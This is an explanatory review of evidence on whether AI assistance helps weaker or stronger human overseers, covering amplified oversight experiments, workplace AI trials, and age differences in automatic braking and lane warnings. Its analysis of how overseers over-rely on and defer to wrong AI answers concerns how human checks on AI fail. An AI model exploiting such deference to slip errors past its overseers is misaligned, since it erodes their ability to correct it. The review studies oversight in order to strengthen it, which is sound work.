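# Does AI assistance help weaker human overseers, or mainly those who are already competent?

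## What the question means and how to measure who gains

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person, the overseer, decides whether an AI system's output or action is right and can reject or correct it if it is not. The overseer may be an online worker grading a chatbot's answers, a doctor reading a scan alongside a program that marks suspicious spots, or a driver watching a car that steers itself. AI systems now produce more than people can check, and some of it is hard for anyone to judge, so developers have begun to give overseers AI help, such as a second model that looks up evidence, points out flaws or argues for an answer. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight when the aim is to let people supervise systems more capable than they are. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) prefer the name amplified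 oversight, because "scalable" can also mean just checking more outputs.

Less capable overseers might gain most from AI assistance because they have more room to improve. But the assistance is sometimes wrong, so overseers have to judge it, and those who judge worst may be the ones it misleads. If assistance brings everyone to an acceptable standard, a developer can use almost anyone as an overseer, but if it works only for people who are already competent, the developer still has to find or train them.

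### Who the overseers are

Paid raters do much of the everyday work of oversight. Developers train language models partly on human judgments of which outputs are helpful, accurate or safe, so errors in those judgments can end up in the model. Jain and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. Working alone, these raters correctly classified AI-written sentences as accurate or inaccurate 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI system that was to assist them.

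Professionals oversee AI differently, by deciding what to do with its output in their own work. They know their field, but trainees and veterans may use the same software. Another group is the judges in experiments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people for one such experiment and chose questions that would be difficult without specialist knowledge. They did this to imitate a future in which the model knows more than anyone available to check it.

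Competence therefore varies with recruitment and knowledge of the subject. It also varies with practice. Jain and colleagues saw their raters improve over successive rounds until forms of help that had been useful stopped helping.

### Competence, reliance and trust

An overseer's baseline competence is how well they do the task without assistance. The gain from assistance is the assisted result minus the unassisted one, for the same person or a comparable group, and it can be negative. Assistance raises the floor when the least competent overseers do better with it than without it, whatever happens to the others. It widens the gap when the difference between more and less competent overseers grows. Both happen when less competent overseers gain a little and more competent ones gain a lot.

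Oversight exists to catch AI-error cases, in which the assisting or supervised system is wrong. Over-reliance means following the system in these cases more often than one would have erred alone. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the system when it is right. A person with calibrated trust avoids both by trusting the system as much as its reliability in the situation warrants. Deference means adopting the system's answer without checking it independently. One source of deference is automation bias, which Recchia and colleagues describe as a tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to neglect evidence against it.

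Researchers use the term "complementarity" for cases where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Recchia and colleagues, however, cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

### Levels of driving automation

Some of the longest experience of ordinary people using and supervising automation comes from cars. An advanced driver assistance system (ADAS) warns the driver, brakes or steers briefly, or controls speed and lane position under the driver's supervision. Engineers grade driving automation by the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an industry standard. Level 0 has no sustained automation. At Level 1 the car continuously controls either speed or steering, and at Level 2 it controls both. *Levels of Automation*,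 a summary from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives the rule for all three as "you drive, you monitor". At Level 3 the system drives, but the person must take over on request. Level 4 needs no driver within a limited area, and Level 5 needs none anywhere.

Automatic emergency braking and collision warnings fall outside the automation levels because they act or alert for a moment and leave the driver's role unchanged. They serve as a backup when the driver lapses. In a Level 2 car, the system handles the controls and the driver watches for its mistakes, so the driver is an overseer in the full sense. This job is hard because, according to NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a page from the US accident investigators, these cars have considerable limitations in detecting hazards, and their drivers can disengage from the task for long periods.

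### Two answers from outside oversight

Field studies of AI at work have produced both answers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; journal version 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as a large software company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not improve significantly and the quality of their chats fell slightly. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 640 Kenyan business owners, some of whom received an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a business guide. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenues and profits. In the version that *Management Science*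 accepted, the adviser lowered performance by nearly 10% among owners who had been doing badly and may have raised it by over 15% among those who had been doing well.

The Kenyan study provides better evidence of harm to the weaker owners than of gains for the stronger ones. In the 2024 version, the 95% confidence interval for the weaker owners' loss runs from 0.03 to 0.15 standard deviations, while the interval for the stronger owners' gain just includes zero.

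The two studies may have come out so differently because their tasks differed. The support company's supplier had trained its assistant on past chats and given extra weight to those of top performers, so it passed on to novices habits that the top performers already had. In Kenya, weak and strong business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each, but they acted on different parts of it. The weaker owners more often cut prices or bought advertising, while the stronger ones picked changes that suited their business, as when the owner of a cybercafé began renting out gaming accessories. Otis and colleagues present this analysis as exploratory, but it is consistent with the difference in tasks. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the same researchers note that on narrow tasks even less skilled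 people can often use the AI's output with little modification. Business owners, like overseers, have to judge which parts of the output to use.

Later trials mostly find larger gains for weaker performers, with some complications. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem to solve, some with an AI assistant and some without. Better-educated participants led by 0.548 standard deviations without the assistant and by 0.139 with it. When everyone then answered further questions unaided, better-educated participants led by 0.200 among those who had used the assistant. In their survey of the field, Cruces and colleagues find that most workplace studies report larger gains for weaker performers. A smaller set, including studies of a university debating competition and of more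 than 160,000 software developers, reports larger gains for stronger performers.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen customer-service agents at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Access to the assistant raised customers' ratings of the weakest fifth of agents by 0.81 points, on a scale of one to five, and lowered those of the best fifth by 0.28. The best agents used the assistant in only 18.3% of cases, against 39.3% for the weakest, but with access to it the best agents spent more time away in other chats and replied more slowly. This suggests that the tool disrupted a routine that had worked.

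### Inexperience and decline

It matters whether a weak performer is inexperienced or weak for some other reason. An inexperienced person lacks knowledge or practice, and assistance can supply the knowledge while the person gains the practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw signs of such learning when technical faults cut off the AI suggestions. Agents who had used the suggestions for some months still handled chats faster than before they had the tool, though outages were rare and the estimates are noisy. New agents with the assistant also reached in two months a level that took those without it more than six months.

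Unlike inexperience, decline can affect people with plenty of practice. An eighty-year-old driver may have more practice than most others on the road and still see less, react later or lose track of a second hazard while dealing with the first. Using a warning system for a year will not restore those abilities, and the driver needs them to respond to a warning. Automatic braking relies less on them. The form of help may therefore matter more in decline than in inexperience, and results for novices do not automatically apply to people whose faculties are failing. Studies of people judging AI output deal almost entirely with missing knowledge or practice, while driving research covers both inexperience and decline.

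### Measures of benefit and two statistical traps

Whether weaker overseers gain "more" depends on whether we measure absolute or relative change. Suppose a safety device cuts crashes per million miles from 10 to 8 among older drivers and from 4 to 3 among middle-aged drivers. Older drivers have the larger absolute gain, at two fewer crashes against one, but middle-aged drivers have the larger percentage gain, at 25% against 20%. Similarly, the gap between the groups shrinks from 6 crashes to 5, but older drivers go from crashing 2.5 times as often as middle-aged drivers to about 2.7 times as often.

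The change in the gap also doesn't show whose performance improved or declined. At Alibaba, the gap between the best and worst fifths of agents narrowed by about 1.1 rating points, but roughly a quarter of that came from the best agents getting worse. The weakest agents did improve, which would satisfy an employer with that goal, but an employer looking only at the gap would also count the best agents' decline as progress.

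Ceiling effects can also make weaker people look like the main beneficiaries. Someone who already gets 95% of a test right can gain at most 5 points, however good the help, so an easy test will show large gains only among those who started low. Cruces and colleagues address this by noting that assisted participants' scores stayed spread out instead of bunching at the maximum. A ceiling also cannot explain the Alibaba result, because the best agents' average fell from about 4 out of 5, a starting point that left them room to improve.

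Regression to the mean is harder to spot. Two people who would each get 70% of questions right in the long run could easily score 12 and 16 on a 20-question test by luck. A researcher who labels them weak and strong and then tests them again should expect 14 from both. The weak one would appear to have gained 10 percentage points and the strong one to have lost 10, although neither received any help.

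The best protection against regression to the mean is a control group sorted by the same earlier scores, because regression then affects both groups equally. The Kenyan and Alibaba trials both have one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose main data come from a gradual rollout rather than a randomised trial, averaged three months of results to measure skill, then checked whether strong agents got worse as weak ones improved. Output rose at all skill levels, which suggests that regression was not the main cause. Regression cannot explain the Kenyan result, because it would have made the weak owners appear to improve, and they did worse.

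### A worked example

Even a sound average can mislead about oversight, as a hypothetical case shows. Two overseers answer two-option questions with advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time. Alone, the weak overseer is right 60% of the time and the strong one 85%. When the AI is right, both follow it 95% of the time. When it is wrong, the weak overseer follows it 90% of the time and the strong one 40%. With only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer chooses the right one.

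The weak overseer's assisted accuracy is then 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 78%, and the strong overseer's is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 88%.

| Share of answers right | Weak overseer | Strong overseer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
| With AI, all questions | 78% | 88% | 10 points |
| With AI, where the AI is right | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| With AI, where the AI is wrong | 10% | 60% | 50 points |

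Over all questions, the weak overseer gains 18 points and the strong one gains 3, so the gap between them falls from 25 points to 10. On the questions the AI gets wrong, the gap doubles from 25 points to 50. This comparison assumes that each person's unaided accuracy is the same on these questions as on the rest. But questions that an AI gets wrong are often harder for people too, which would lower both overseers' unaided accuracy on them.

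Both overseers over-rely on the AI. On the questions it gets wrong, the weak overseer would err 40% of the time alone but errs 90% of the time with assistance. For the strong overseer, the error rate rises from 15% to 40%. They differ in how many AI errors they catch relative to the correct answers they reject. Out of 100 questions, each rejects 4 correct answers. The weak overseer catches only 2 of the AI's 20 errors and ends up below the 80% that the AI scores alone. The strong overseer catches 12, and only that pairing achieves complementarity.

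The average becomes even less informative as the AI improves. If the AI's reliability rises to 95% and both overseers keep the same habits, the overall gap between them drops to 2.5 points, although neither has become better at catching mistakes and the gap on the AI-error cases is still 50 points.

The example assumes that competent people are better at telling good advice from bad, which may not be true in practice. Ni and colleagues measured how often agents used AI suggestions that matched the type of problem they later recorded, and how often they used suggestions that didn't. The best fifth of agents used matching suggestions 19.7% of the time and mismatched ones 15.5% of the time. For the weakest fifth, the rates were 40.4% and 37.0%. The best agents used both kinds far less often, but they were hardly more selective. A mismatch is only a rough sign of an AI error, so this result casts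 doubt on the assumption but doesn't refute it.

In the limiting case of full deference, both overseers accept every answer. Both score 80%, so the gap between them disappears, but neither is providing any oversight. The weak overseer does 20 points better than when working alone, and 2 points better than when making some attempt to check. The strong one loses 5 points, and all 20 errors go through. An evaluation based only on average accuracy would therefore favour a weak overseer who had stopped checking. This is one reason Recchia and colleagues want researchers to test whether an oversight method beats deferring to the model.

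## Automatic braking in crash records: smaller reductions for older drivers

Automatic emergency braking can help even a driver who does nothing. When its sensors detect a vehicle ahead, it warns the driver, adds force if the driver brakes too gently, and applies the brakes itself if the driver doesn't brake at all. Unlike AI advice, which an overseer must decide whether to follow, it can work without a decision from the driver. Crash records show larger gains for young drivers but not for old ones, although the system might be expected to help both groups more because they are more likely to miss a hazard.

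### Estimates by age

The largest set of records comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the regulator NHTSA pool data. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs it as an independent third party. Nine carmakers listed the equipment on 98 million cars and light trucks from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE compared these lists with police records of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states and found 7.7 million vehicles that appeared in both.

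PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) estimates that automatic braking makes cars 49% less likely to run into the back of another vehicle (95% confidence interval 48% to 50%). A follow-up report, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), puts the reduction at 52.3% for drivers under 25, 49.7% for those aged 25 to 64, 42.4% at 65 to 74 and 35.3% at 75 and over.

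The percentage reduction for the oldest drivers was only about two-thirds of that for the youngest. Their reduction of a third is still a large benefit that few safety devices match.

### How quasi-induced exposure works

To compare crash rates properly, a researcher needs to know how far each group of cars has travelled, which police reports don't record. Quasi-induced exposure uses a second type of crash, called a control crash, as a substitute for mileage. The safety system must not affect control crashes, and they must become more frequent the more a car is on the road. PARTS used crashes in which another vehicle runs into the back of the car being studied. A car's own automatic brake isn't designed to prevent these, and a car that spends twice as long in traffic should have about twice as many.

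The calculation has three steps. For cars with automatic braking, divide the number of striking crashes by the number of control crashes. Do the same for cars without it. Then divide the first result by the second to get an odds ratio, and subtract that from one:

Reduction = 1 − (striking ÷ control, with the system) ÷ (striking ÷ control, without it)

An appendix to the 2026 PARTS report has the numbers needed to do this for each age group. Among drivers aged 14 to 24, about 20,660 of the 116,083 striking cars (17.8%) had automatic braking and 95,420 did not. Of the 83,650 cars in control crashes, about 28,690 (34.3%) had it and 54,960 did not. Cars with the system had 0.72 striking crashes for every control crash (20,660 ÷ 28,690), while cars without it had 1.74 (95,420 ÷ 54,960). The odds ratio is 0.41, a reduction of about 59%.

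Among drivers aged 75 and over, 31.5% of striking cars and 44.5% of control cars had automatic braking. The odds ratio is 0.57, a reduction of about 43%.

In striking crashes, the share of cars with automatic braking rose from 17.8% among the youngest drivers to 31.5% among the oldest. Part of that rise occurred because older people drive better-equipped cars, so without the control crashes, the system could seem to work worse for older drivers than it does.

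The table gives the results for all ages, with the three middle age groups combined. The crude reductions come directly from the 2026 counts, and the adjusted ones are the 2025 estimates.

| Driver age | Striking crashes per 100 control crashes, without the system | With the system | Crude reduction | Adjusted reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 174 | 72 | 59% | 52.3% |
| 25–64 | 75 | 32 | 57% | 49.7% |
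| 65–74 | 60 | 30 | 50% | 42.4% |
| 75 and over | 89 | 51 | 43% | 35.3% |

Each reduction compares drivers of similar age. Even if other vehicles hit older drivers unusually often, the result is not biased as long as this happens equally often with and without automatic braking. It would be biased if the system itself changed the number of control crashes. For instance, if automatic braking made cars stop so abruptly that others hit them from behind, the extra control crashes would make the system look better than it is. PARTS concedes that its control crashes may be imperfect, but its later research with actual mileage data supports using them.

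The 2026 report was designed to find conditions in which cars with a system make up an unexpectedly large share of the relevant crashes, so that engineers and researchers can investigate them. It does not itself calculate reductions from these counts. PARTS stresses that the analysis is based on which equipment cars had and cannot identify causes.

### Why the adjusted reductions are smaller

A crude reduction includes the effects of any other differences between cars with automatic braking and cars without it. Cars with the system tend to be newer, and newer cars have fewer crashes for other reasons too. The 2025 study therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors at once affect the odds of an outcome. Besides automatic braking, the factors included model year, type of vehicle, the driver's age and sex, alcohol, distraction, weather, light, the speed limit and the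 shape of the road.

Few cars built from 2020 onwards lack automatic braking, which leaves little to compare the equipped cars with. PARTS therefore measured how the odds of a striking crash changed from one model year to the next among 2015 to 2019 cars without the system. It assumed that this trend continued after 2019 and subtracted it from the apparent benefit. If the trend did not continue, the estimates for the newest cars are inaccurate.

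Across all ages, the counts in the 2025 study give a crude reduction of 58%, which falls to 49% after adjustment. Adjustment lowers the reduction for every age group in the table by six to eight percentage points. The difference between the youngest and oldest drivers hardly changes, from 16 points to 17, so the newness of the cars is unlikely to explain that difference.

### Insurance claims for Honda, Kia and Subaru cars

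Insurance records show a similar pattern. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a nonprofit that analyses insurers' data, compared claims for cars of the same model with and without crash-avoidance packages, separately for Honda, Kia and Subaru. *Insurance data show bigger benefits for young drivers from crash avoidance tech* (2021), a summary by HLDI's partner, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that claims for vehicle and property damage generally fell most for drivers under 25. The Kia and Subaru packages included automatic braking and reduced claims more than Honda's, which only gave warnings, but the age trend was similar for all three.

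HLDI's *Impact of Honda Accord collision avoidance features on claim frequency* (2021) gives the detailed results for Honda. It covers Accords from model years 2013 to 2015, some of which warned drivers of an impending frontal collision or a drift out of the lane. Some also had LaneWatch, a camera that shows the driver the passenger side of the car when the turn signal is on. The table shows how each feature changed the number of claims. An asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

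| Feature and type of claim | Under 25 | 25–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings: damage to other people's property | −16.5% | −11.5% | −3.0%* |
| Warnings: injuries to other people | −22.3% | −21.2% | −12.8% |
| Warnings: injuries in the insured car | −6.3%* | −22.3% | −22.7% |
| LaneWatch: damage to other people's property | −8.6% | −9.3% | −13.2% |
| LaneWatch: injuries to other people | −10.6%* | −11.8% | −24.3% |

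The effect of the warnings differs most clearly by age in property damage. The interval for the youngest drivers runs from a 21.3% reduction to an 11.4% reduction, and the interval for the oldest runs from a 7.1% reduction to a 1.3% increase, so the two do not overlap. Claims for injuries in the insured car fell as much for drivers aged 65 and over as for the middle group, and the result for the youngest is too imprecise to rank. These injury figures come from medical payment coverage, which insurers sell in the 33 states where the driver at fault pays first for injuries.

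The youngest group accounted for only 7% of the insured time in the study, and its results have changed considerably as data accumulated. In HLDI's 2015 edition, warnings appeared to cut young drivers' claims for injuries to others by 44.5%, but by 2021 the figure was half that.

LaneWatch is poor evidence that some kinds of assistance suit older drivers better, although the oldest drivers seemed to gain most from it. Honda fitted the camera only to certain trim levels, the equipment packages in which it sells a model, and people who buy the better-equipped versions may differ from those who don't. To remove the effect of trim level, HLDI added 2012 Accords, which came in comparable trim levels but had none of these features. The results for the warnings held up, but cars with LaneWatch now showed more property damage claims than cars without it. HLDI had too little data to repeat the check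 for each age group, though it expected the same outcome.

The ages in these studies are also approximate. Insurers assign each car a "rated driver", the person they think poses the greatest risk of a claim, and HLDI does not know who was driving. If a parent crashes a car rated for a teenager, the crash counts as the teenager's. Such errors usually make differences between age groups look smaller, and they make the exact figures less reliable.

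### Do older drivers have different crashes?

Much of the insurance result may be due to younger and older drivers having different kinds of crashes. IIHS notes that rear-end and run-off-road crashes, which these systems are meant to prevent, are more common among young drivers. Suppose rear-end crashes account for 30% of young drivers' claims and 15% of older drivers', and a system halves these crashes in both groups. Total claims would then fall by 15% among young drivers and 7.5% among older drivers, even though the system works equally well for both.

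IIHS researchers have found that intersection assistance, which helps a driver who is turning or pulling out across traffic, suits older drivers' crashes better than automatic braking does, but fewer cars have it. Research of this kind counts the crashes that a feature might address, not how many it would prevent in practice. PARTS lists automatic braking at intersections among the newer features it has yet to evaluate.

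The mix of crash types cannot explain the PARTS result in the same way, because PARTS counted only rear-end crashes when it evaluated automatic braking. However, PARTS found automatic braking less effective at intersections, on curves, on wet roads, in the dark and where speed limits were low. If older drivers have a larger share of their rear-end crashes in some of these conditions, the system will seem to work worse for them, which could explain part of the difference by age. The regression adjusts for each condition's effect on the odds of a crash, but it does not fully separate the conditions' effects on the system's performance, because PARTS tested those one at a time.

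Automatic braking works less well when another vehicle changes lanes into the car's path, and the 2026 report raises the possibility that the way older people drive leads to this more often. PARTS calls the idea speculative because it did not examine what the other vehicle was doing before the crash.

Cautious driving might also explain part of the smaller reduction. Drivers who keep a long distance from the car in front avoid the simplest rear-end crashes without help, and automatic braking may be less able to prevent the crashes they still have. This would fit drivers aged 65 to 74, who have the lowest rate of hitting the car in front without the system. It does not fit the oldest drivers, who have the smallest percentage reduction but a higher rate without the system than middle-aged drivers.

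PARTS found no sign that automatic braking was more effective for distracted drivers. But police can't always tell whether a driver was distracted, so braking when drivers aren't paying attention may still explain why the young benefit from the system.

### Do older drivers switch the systems off?

The PARTS and HLDI data show what equipment a car had when it left the factory, but not whether it was on when the car crashed. If older drivers switched their systems off more often than younger drivers, the benefit would appear to shrink with age even if the technology worked equally well for everyone who used it.

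Switching off could explain the whole difference in the PARTS figures only if older drivers did it much more often than younger ones. If all drivers under 25 left automatic braking on, and it gave every user the same 52.3% reduction, about a third of drivers aged 75 and over would need to have it off to bring their average down to 35.3%. HLDI cites IIHS surveys in which large majorities of owners left such systems on, so switching off is unlikely to explain the whole difference. It could still explain some of it, because IIHS had no way to measure use by age.

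It is more plausible that drivers switch off lane systems. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (PARTS, 2025) cites research showing that drivers use lane-keeping systems less than the other features PARTS examined. Cars with systems that both correct drifting and keep the car centred in its lane had only about 4% fewer single-vehicle crashes in which the car left the road. The 2025 studies found no age difference in that benefit. The 2026 analysis found that, among drivers aged 65 and over, cars with these systems made up a larger share of road-departure crashes than expected, but it could not establish whether those drivers had the systems on.

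### Do slower responses matter?

The driver's own response still matters in a car with automatic braking. Every car with automatic braking in the PARTS data also gave collision warnings, so the estimated reduction includes both crashes that the brakes prevented and crashes that drivers avoided after a warning. The brakes may also slow a car without stopping it, and a car can pass one of NHTSA's tests by slowing enough, even if it still touches the target. When the brakes only slow the car, a driver who reacts quickly to the warning might avoid the collision, while a slower driver would still have a milder crash, which PARTS would count.

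If older drivers benefit less because they respond slowly, the gap between them and younger drivers should be larger when a system only warns than when it also brakes. The two main sources give some support for this. With Honda's warnings, the reduction in property damage claims for drivers aged 65 and over was less than a fifth of the reduction for the youngest group. With automatic braking, the reduction even for drivers aged 75 and over was about two-thirds of that for the youngest group. But Honda's figures cover claims from all kinds of crash, so the mix of crashes could also explain the difference. Simulator experiments test responses to warnings better because every driver faces the same hazard.

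In its injury study, PARTS again found that automatic braking was less effective for older drivers across all rear-end crashes. For crashes that caused a moderate or worse injury, where the reduction over all ages was 55.3%, it found no statistically significant difference by driver age. This would make sense if older drivers have more crashes that the system makes less severe but does not prevent, since a crash that no longer causes such an injury still counts in the total.

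That reading is uncertain for two reasons. First, the moderate-or-worse category contains only 8,375 striking crashes by cars with the system, compared with 115,223 of any severity, and PARTS used a conservative test, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Second, the reduction in injury crashes was also smaller when somebody over 65 was in the car. That person was probably often the driver but could have been a passenger, and older people are more easily injured.

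Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists showed little difference by age. PARTS estimated that it reduced frontal crashes with them by 9%, and neither of its 2025 studies detected an effect of driver age. In the 2026 analysis, the share of cars with the system in these crashes was close to their share in the control crashes at nearly every age. The exception was drivers aged 65 to 74, who had fewer such crashes in cars with the system than their control crashes would suggest. If anything, this points to a larger benefit, but PARTS could not explain it and suspects the small sample. If slow responses always reduced the value of automatic braking, one would expect a smaller benefit for older drivers here too. However, with an average effect of 9% and only about 4,200 relevant crashes by cars with the system, a moderate difference between age groups could go undetected.

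### Age as a measure of ability

The studies record drivers' ages, but not their driving ability, eyesight, reaction time or memory. Age is an imperfect proxy for decline, because many people over 75 see and react well and some younger people do not. If automatic braking failed only drivers whose abilities had declined a great deal, the average for everyone over 75 would overstate its benefit to them and understate its benefit to healthy drivers of the same age.

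Youth is also an imperfect measure of inexperience. Drivers under 25 have had less practice, but they may also take more risks, and the two effects can't be separated in crash records. When a system brakes for someone who follows too closely, it may be compensating for risk-taking rather than a lack of skill.

With those reservations, the inexperienced group gained most and the ageing group least in percentage terms. The order changes slightly when we count crashes prevented. In the PARTS counts, automatic braking was associated with 102 fewer striking crashes per 100 control crashes among drivers under 25, 43 fewer at 25 to 64, 30 fewer at 65 to 74 and 38 fewer at 75 and over. The oldest drivers gained more than those aged 65 to 74, despite a smaller percentage reduction, because they started from a higher rate. Applying the adjusted percentages to the same starting rates lowers all four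 numbers but doesn't change their order.

The same holds per mile driven if control crashes represent mileage equally well at every age. This assumption is stronger than the percentage reductions require, because other vehicles may run into old and young drivers at different rates.

On that assumption, automatic braking made both the youngest and oldest drivers safer, but only the youngest moved closer to the crash rate of drivers aged 25 to 64. Without it, drivers under 25 had 99 more striking crashes per 100 control crashes than that middle group, and with it they had 40 more. For drivers aged 75 and over, the difference grew from 14 to 19 because, although they became much safer, the middle group improved by more.

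## Warnings in the driving simulator: who responds to them

Unlike automatic braking, a warning works only if the driver notices it, understands it, decides what to do and acts in time. Ageing can slow each of these steps, so warnings might help older drivers least. Simulator experiments can test this by comparing the same drivers with and without a warning.

### From warning to response

Drivers need eyesight and attention to notice a warning. The US Federal Highway Administration distinguishes selective attention (picking out the most critical information) from divided attention (following several sources at once). A driver reading a sign while holding the lane needs both to notice a dashboard light. *The Effects of an In-vehicle Collision Warning System* (Shichrur, Ratzon and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which drivers over 65 identified fewer of the hazards at the edge of the scene.

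The driver then has to connect the signal with a hazard. Aksan, Sager and colleagues point out in *Effectiveness of a Heads-Up Adaptive Lane Deviation Warning System* (2015) that people with cognitive impairments may have difficulty with this, and that a warning could even distract them from driving.

In the study *Simulated driving behavior over the adult age span*, old adults who had stopped at an intersection also took longer than middle-aged adults to decide and act, especially when distracted.

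The last step is moving a hand or foot. Lester, Sager and colleagues (2015), in *Pilot Results on Forward Collision Warning System Effectiveness in Older Drivers*, timed the stages of this movement when a pedestrian stepped out in front of the car. In this small study, older drivers were slower to release the accelerator and touch the brake, but once they had touched it they took no longer to press it fully.

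Older drivers who react more slowly in laboratory tests do not necessarily respond later on the road. *Use, perceptions, and benefits of automotive technologies among aging drivers* (2016), a review of 271 publications by Eby, Molnar and colleagues, describes simulator studies in which older drivers reacted to collision events as quickly as younger ones, despite slower reactions in a laboratory test. The older drivers also drove more slowly and kept a longer distance from the car in front, which leaves more time to respond.

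### The first Iowa experiment

Aksan and colleagues tested a lane departure warning on 24 drivers aged 25 to 50 and 22 aged 66 to 87. Yellow circles appeared in the driver's view of the road when the car began to drift, and turned red when a tyre reached the lane marking. Drivers made up to four visits, two weeks apart, and on each visit drove the same route with and without warnings, in random order. An earlier road test had always begun with the warnings off, so its results could have come from practice.

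In the drives without warnings, the computer still recorded when the circles would have appeared. This let the researchers measure, in both conditions, the time from the start of a drift until the driver had corrected it.

With warnings, the younger drivers corrected drifts 1.63 seconds sooner on average, and the older drivers 1.22 seconds sooner. One of the 24 younger drivers and five of the 22 older ones did worse with the warnings. The age groups did not differ significantly without warnings, but with them the older drivers were significantly slower to correct drifts. The warnings did not change how closely either group kept to the speed limit, which suggests that they improved lane keeping specifically rather than making people drive more carefully in general.

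Aksan and colleagues concluded that younger drivers benefited more from the warnings, but individual results varied too much to establish this. Younger drivers' average gain was 0.41 seconds larger. Given the published spread of results, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly 0.7 seconds in the older drivers' favour to 1.5 seconds in the younger drivers' favour. The age gap was statistically significant with warnings, but this doesn't prove that warnings widened it, because a gap could have existed without them and gone undetected.

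The five older drivers who were slower with a warning are more suggestive. If about a quarter of older drivers really are slowed by warnings, then warnings harm a sizeable minority despite the good average. But correction times vary from one drive to the next, so some of the five may have been slower by chance, and the difference between one in 24 and five in 22 was only marginally significant.

### Processing speed

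The researchers also tested the drivers' mental abilities. They measured processing speed with three tasks: fitting pegs into a board, joining numbers in order, and a computer test of how quickly a person picks up information across the field of view. The table shows how scores correlated with correction times. A negative correlation means drivers with higher scores tended to correct their drifts sooner.

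| Ability | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Processing speed | −0.34 | −0.60 |
| Copying and judging shapes | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Memory | −0.19 | −0.36 |
| Planning and switching between tasks | −0.28 | −0.36 |

Processing speed accounted for about 12% of the variation in correction times without warnings and 36% with them (the squares of the correlations). It was the only ability for which the increase was statistically significant.

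A likely reason is that, without a warning, drivers correct a drift when they happen to notice it, which depends partly on where they are looking. The warning gives everyone a signal at the same point in the drift, so performance depends more on each driver's own ability to respond quickly.

Processing speed could predict correction time better with warnings than without them even if quick and slow drivers gained equally. Suppose that without warnings quick drivers take 4 seconds on average and slow ones 5, with wide variation in both groups. Warnings then lower the averages to 2.5 and 3.5 seconds and remove most of the variation. Both groups gain 1.5 seconds, but processing speed now predicts correction time much better because less random variation obscures the difference between them.

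Drivers with higher processing speed gained more from the warnings. Among drivers with equal correction times without warnings, those one standard deviation higher in processing speed were about half a standard deviation faster with warnings. The result held when Aksan and colleagues also adjusted for the other three abilities.

Even this is not conclusive, because correction times from a few short drives are a noisy measure of ordinary skill. Two drivers with equal times may not be equally good at keeping their lane. If the one with faster processing is generally better at it, part of that advantage will look like a gain from the warning. The analysis also pooled both age groups, so the apparent effect of processing speed may partly be an effect of age.

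### The larger Iowa samples

*Individual differences in cognitive functioning* (Aksan, Sager and Hacker, 2017), a later paper from the same project, covers 38 older and 40 younger drivers. Warnings helped drivers correct a drift 1.34 seconds sooner on average (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.57), but did not make them drift less often. The time saved was similar in both age groups and stayed the same over the four visits.

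This removes the main support for the claim that older drivers gain less on average. The larger sample comes from the same project and probably includes many of the original 46 people, so it isn't an independent replication. But the first claim was already weak, and the larger sample is better evidence.

The finding about ability held up better. Processing speed still predicted how well both younger and older drivers kept their lane, while memory, spatial skill and planning tended to predict it only among older drivers. Mental ability therefore remained a useful guide to how well a driver would perform, even though age was a poor guide to how much that driver would gain from the warnings.

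*Benefits from Heads-Up Lane Departure Warnings Predicts Safety in the Real-World* (Aksan, Sager and colleagues, 2016), a companion paper on nearly the same number of drivers, shows that older drivers were on average 0.47 seconds slower than younger drivers to correct a drift. With warnings, older drivers performed about as well as younger drivers did without them. But the younger drivers improved just as much with warnings, so the gap between the groups stayed about the same.

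These drivers also took a standard drive on real roads, during which researchers counted their safety errors. The total time a driver spent in the simulator drifting far enough to trigger the warning predicted the number of errors, with a correlation of at least 0.45, but average correction time did not. Warnings also reduced that total by about a minute per simulator drive. This makes the simulator result more credible as a measure of safety, although the correlation only shows that people who drift a lot also make more errors, not that drifting less because of a warning would prevent those errors.

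The Iowa warnings were unusually well suited to older people because Aksan and colleagues designed them around the limitations of ageing drivers. The warnings appeared in the forward view, looked unlike anything in the scene and had an early and a late stage. This design makes them easier to notice and understand, so drivers differ mainly in how quickly they respond. A small dashboard light might produce a larger age gap, and the 2017 paper describes the system as "idealized".

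### Warnings of a collision ahead

Lester and colleagues tested a forward collision warning in the same project. Drivers approached a parked bus on a city street, and a pedestrian walked out from behind it. The warning was a red bar and a loud tone. Both age groups responded sooner with it, but the researchers reported that older drivers gained less in how soon they released the accelerator and first touched the brake.

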